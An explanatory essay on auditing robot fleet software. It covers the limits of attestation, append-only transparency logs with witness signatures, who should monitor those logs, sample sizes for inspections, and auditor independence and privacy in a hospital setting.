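Attestation identifies the software a machine is running but doesn't show that the software behaves safely. The Waymo release that led cars to drive past stopped school buses was the version the company meant to install, so those cars would have passed an attestation check.

The report may also be out of date. The random number proves that robot 17 signed its report today, but the hashes may come from its last restart three weeks ago. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues add that a device can change immediately after it produces evidence. The report will leave out anything the robot has learned since start-up. Like secure boot, it will also miss a program that an intruder loaded into memory. Restarting the robot would give newer measurements but erase any program that existed only in memory, so an auditor who suspects a break-in should copy the memory first.

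Measuring programs as they launch narrows this gap. *Privadome* (2022) describes a system for delivery drones that does this as well as measuring the software at start-up. Its prototype can still miss a change made between the check and the program's use. The paper suggests also recording the path a running program takes through its code, which could expose an attack on a program that was genuine when it started.

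The chain also has to cover shared libraries, each with its own line in the manifest. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) describes attacks on ROS 2 through its configuration and a modified copy of OpenSSL, a library that programs use for encryption. The attacks let an intruder read the robot's data or take control of the robot. Checks on the boot loader and kernel wouldn't have revealed the modified library.

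The same researchers left open who should check a robot's attestation and what should happen when a robot fails the check. An owner can decide both in advance. In the hospital, the IT duty officer could receive the results and park any robot that fails, but returning it to service would still require the usual approvals.

### How a public log exposes a secret version

A maker might sign a special version of its software for one customer's robots, perhaps because a government ordered it to or an employee took a bribe. Robots that check only for the maker's signature will accept it. Attackers have used official signatures this way before. *Contour* (2017) gives the example of Flame, malware discovered in 2012, which carried a signature from a rogue Microsoft certificate and passed as a routine Microsoft update.

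A signature identifies who signed a file but doesn't show what else that signer has signed. An append-only log can show this. Its operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without being caught. The maker enters the hash of every version it releases, and robots refuse any version whose hash isn't in the log. If the maker creates a special version, it must either publish it in the log, where customers and competitors can see it, or leave it out and have the robots reject it.

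Google has kept a log of the system software for its Pixel phones since 2023, and it now keeps one of its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a certificate of origin and a log entry a "certificate of intent". If an app released after that date has Google's signature but no log entry, Google did not intend to release it. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* reports that Google is working to include outside developers. A robot app store would also have to include them.

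A robot can check an entry without downloading the whole log. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one "root hash" is left, so changing any entry changes the root.

Suppose manifest 43 is one of eight entries in the log. The operator sends the robot three hashes, which cover the entry next to manifest 43, the neighbouring pair, and the other four entries. The robot combines them with its own hash of manifest 43. If the result matches the root hash, the manifest is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

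The operator must also be able to prove that no entries have disappeared from the log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a similar log for the certificates that identify websites. A second proof, of at most 21 hashes for a million entries, shows that today's log begins with every entry in yesterday's. An operator who had deleted an entry couldn't produce this proof.

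However, a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to the robot and the other to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prevent this. One remedy is to add witnesses, which are independently run computers that sign a root hash only if it extends the last one they saw. If the robot requires signatures from three of five witnesses, any two groups of three share a member, so the operator can't get enough signatures for two conflicting logs unless at least one witness signs both.

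The robot should check the proof and the witnesses' signatures before it installs anything. *Contour* warns that a malicious update could switch off later checks. If the proof and signatures arrive with the update, the robot can verify them even on a network that an attacker controls.

A log can hold more than hashes. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a log for the Linux distribution Debian that would link each program to its source code and the person who authorised it. It would also reveal releases whose version numbers had not increased properly. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general design for logging signed statements, which may include release approvals and records of where software went. They stress that such a log makes dishonest signers accountable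 but doesn't stop them.

### Who has to watch the log

Witnesses check that the log is consistent, but transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* points out that they can't determine whether a firmware entry is legitimate. Someone who knows what the log should contain has to read the entries.

Cloudflare, a large internet company that runs certificate logs itself, failed to do this. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them from other people and has no evidence that anyone exploited them. According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing the certificates: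 its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its filters were inadequate, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because there were already too many alerts.

At least three groups should watch a log of robot software. The maker should compare the log with its own list of releases every day, because an entry it didn't make suggests somebody else is using its keys. Owners should look for versions meant for their robots that nobody told them about. A regulator or independent laboratory can look for patterns across many customers. A hospital with 24 robots is unlikely to check a log every morning, but a group of hospitals could pay one service to do it. The service should send its alerts to a named person who is allowed to stop an installation.

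### How many robots to inspect

Attestation can cover a whole fleet in minutes, but a technician may have to open a robot and read its storage to find what attestation misses. If each inspection takes 40 minutes, inspecting 10,000 robots would take nearly 6,700 hours, so the auditor has to use a sample.

If 1% of a large fleet runs unapproved software, the chance that *n* randomly chosen robots all run approved software is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. Inspecting about 300 robots therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one with unapproved software, and takes 200 hours.

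If all 300 are clean, the auditor can't conclude that the whole fleet is. In a fleet of 10,000, the result is still consistent with nearly 100 altered robots. The number also rises quickly when the problem is rarer or harder to see:

| Share of robots with unapproved software | Chance that an inspection recognises it | Robots to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
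| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |

Sampling is a poor way to find an attack on one particular robot. If a single robot out of 10,000 is affected, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Attestation from every robot and a closely monitored log are better protection. In a small fleet the auditor should inspect every robot, because to have a 95% chance of finding one altered robot among the hospital's 24, she would have to inspect 23 of them.

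The auditor must choose robots at random, and the people under audit shouldn't know in advance which ones she will inspect. Inspecting 300 robots from the three nearest warehouses won't show what a technician did at a fourth. If the owner learns the list early, somebody may restore the approved software on those robots before the inspection. The auditor can also inspect robots that seem risky, such as those that went a long time without restarting, but she should report those results separately because they don't represent the fleet.

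### Who should audit, and what they may see

The auditor shouldn't have written, approved or installed any of the changes, or report to anyone who did, and shouldn't hold a signing key. The maker's staff understand the code best, but they would be checking their colleagues. The owner's staff know the site, but one of them may have made the unapproved change, as in the hospital. An outside firm is more independent, although whoever pays it can choose another firm next year. Government inspectors don't depend on a client's fees, but they can't visit every warehouse.

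Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, argues that a lack of accountability among robot vendors shifts the burden of security to users. A factory with two robot arms can't afford to audit the maker's whole release process. It would be fairer for the maker to pay for an outside audit of its releases, with the auditor reporting to customers as well. Each owner would then need to check only its own robots and approvals. The audit contract should set a fee that doesn't depend on the findings and allow the auditor to report a danger to the authorities.

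The auditor needs to be able to read the manifests, change records, test results, attestation reports and login records, and to examine the robots she selects. She doesn't need to install software or sign anything, and being able to do either would make her another possible source of unapproved changes.

Makers may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. Comparing hashes avoids most of this problem, because the auditor can confirm that a robot runs the approved weights without seeing them. However, hashes reveal values that are easy to guess. If a file contains only a speed limit between 0.1 and 2.0 metres per second, in steps of 0.1, anyone can hash all twenty possibilities and see which matches. Adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it prevents this. The design by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also allows encrypted log entries, but only people with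 the decryption key could then check what an entry contains.

An auditor needs more than a hash to find out whether an unexplained change to the weights makes a robot unsafe. She has to run tests or look at how the maker trained the weights. The maker can let her do this on its premises, under a confidentiality agreement that doesn't stop her from reporting a danger. Attestation can restrict her access, however. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe manufacturers using it to release a learned model only to approved hardware, partly to hide the model's details from customers. An owner who accepts this arrangement should make sure the contract gives the auditor access.

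Attestation reports are sensitive too, because they can help an attacker choose a target by revealing which robots run a version with a known weakness. The public log should therefore show which versions exist, while the hospital keeps a private list of which robot runs which version.

The people around the robot have the strongest claim to privacy, since most of them never agreed to an audit. A delivery robot's memory may contain pictures of patients, and its journey times can show when a nurse left the ward. The auditor can usually begin with hashes, version numbers and installation times, which can be checked without looking at pictures of anybody. If a change in the robot's memory remains unexplained, the hospital's data-protection officer can open the relevant files with the auditor, blur the faces, and record what they looked at. The hospital should also decide in advance how long to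 keep any copied files, because storing every robot's camera footage for years would create a new risk to patients.
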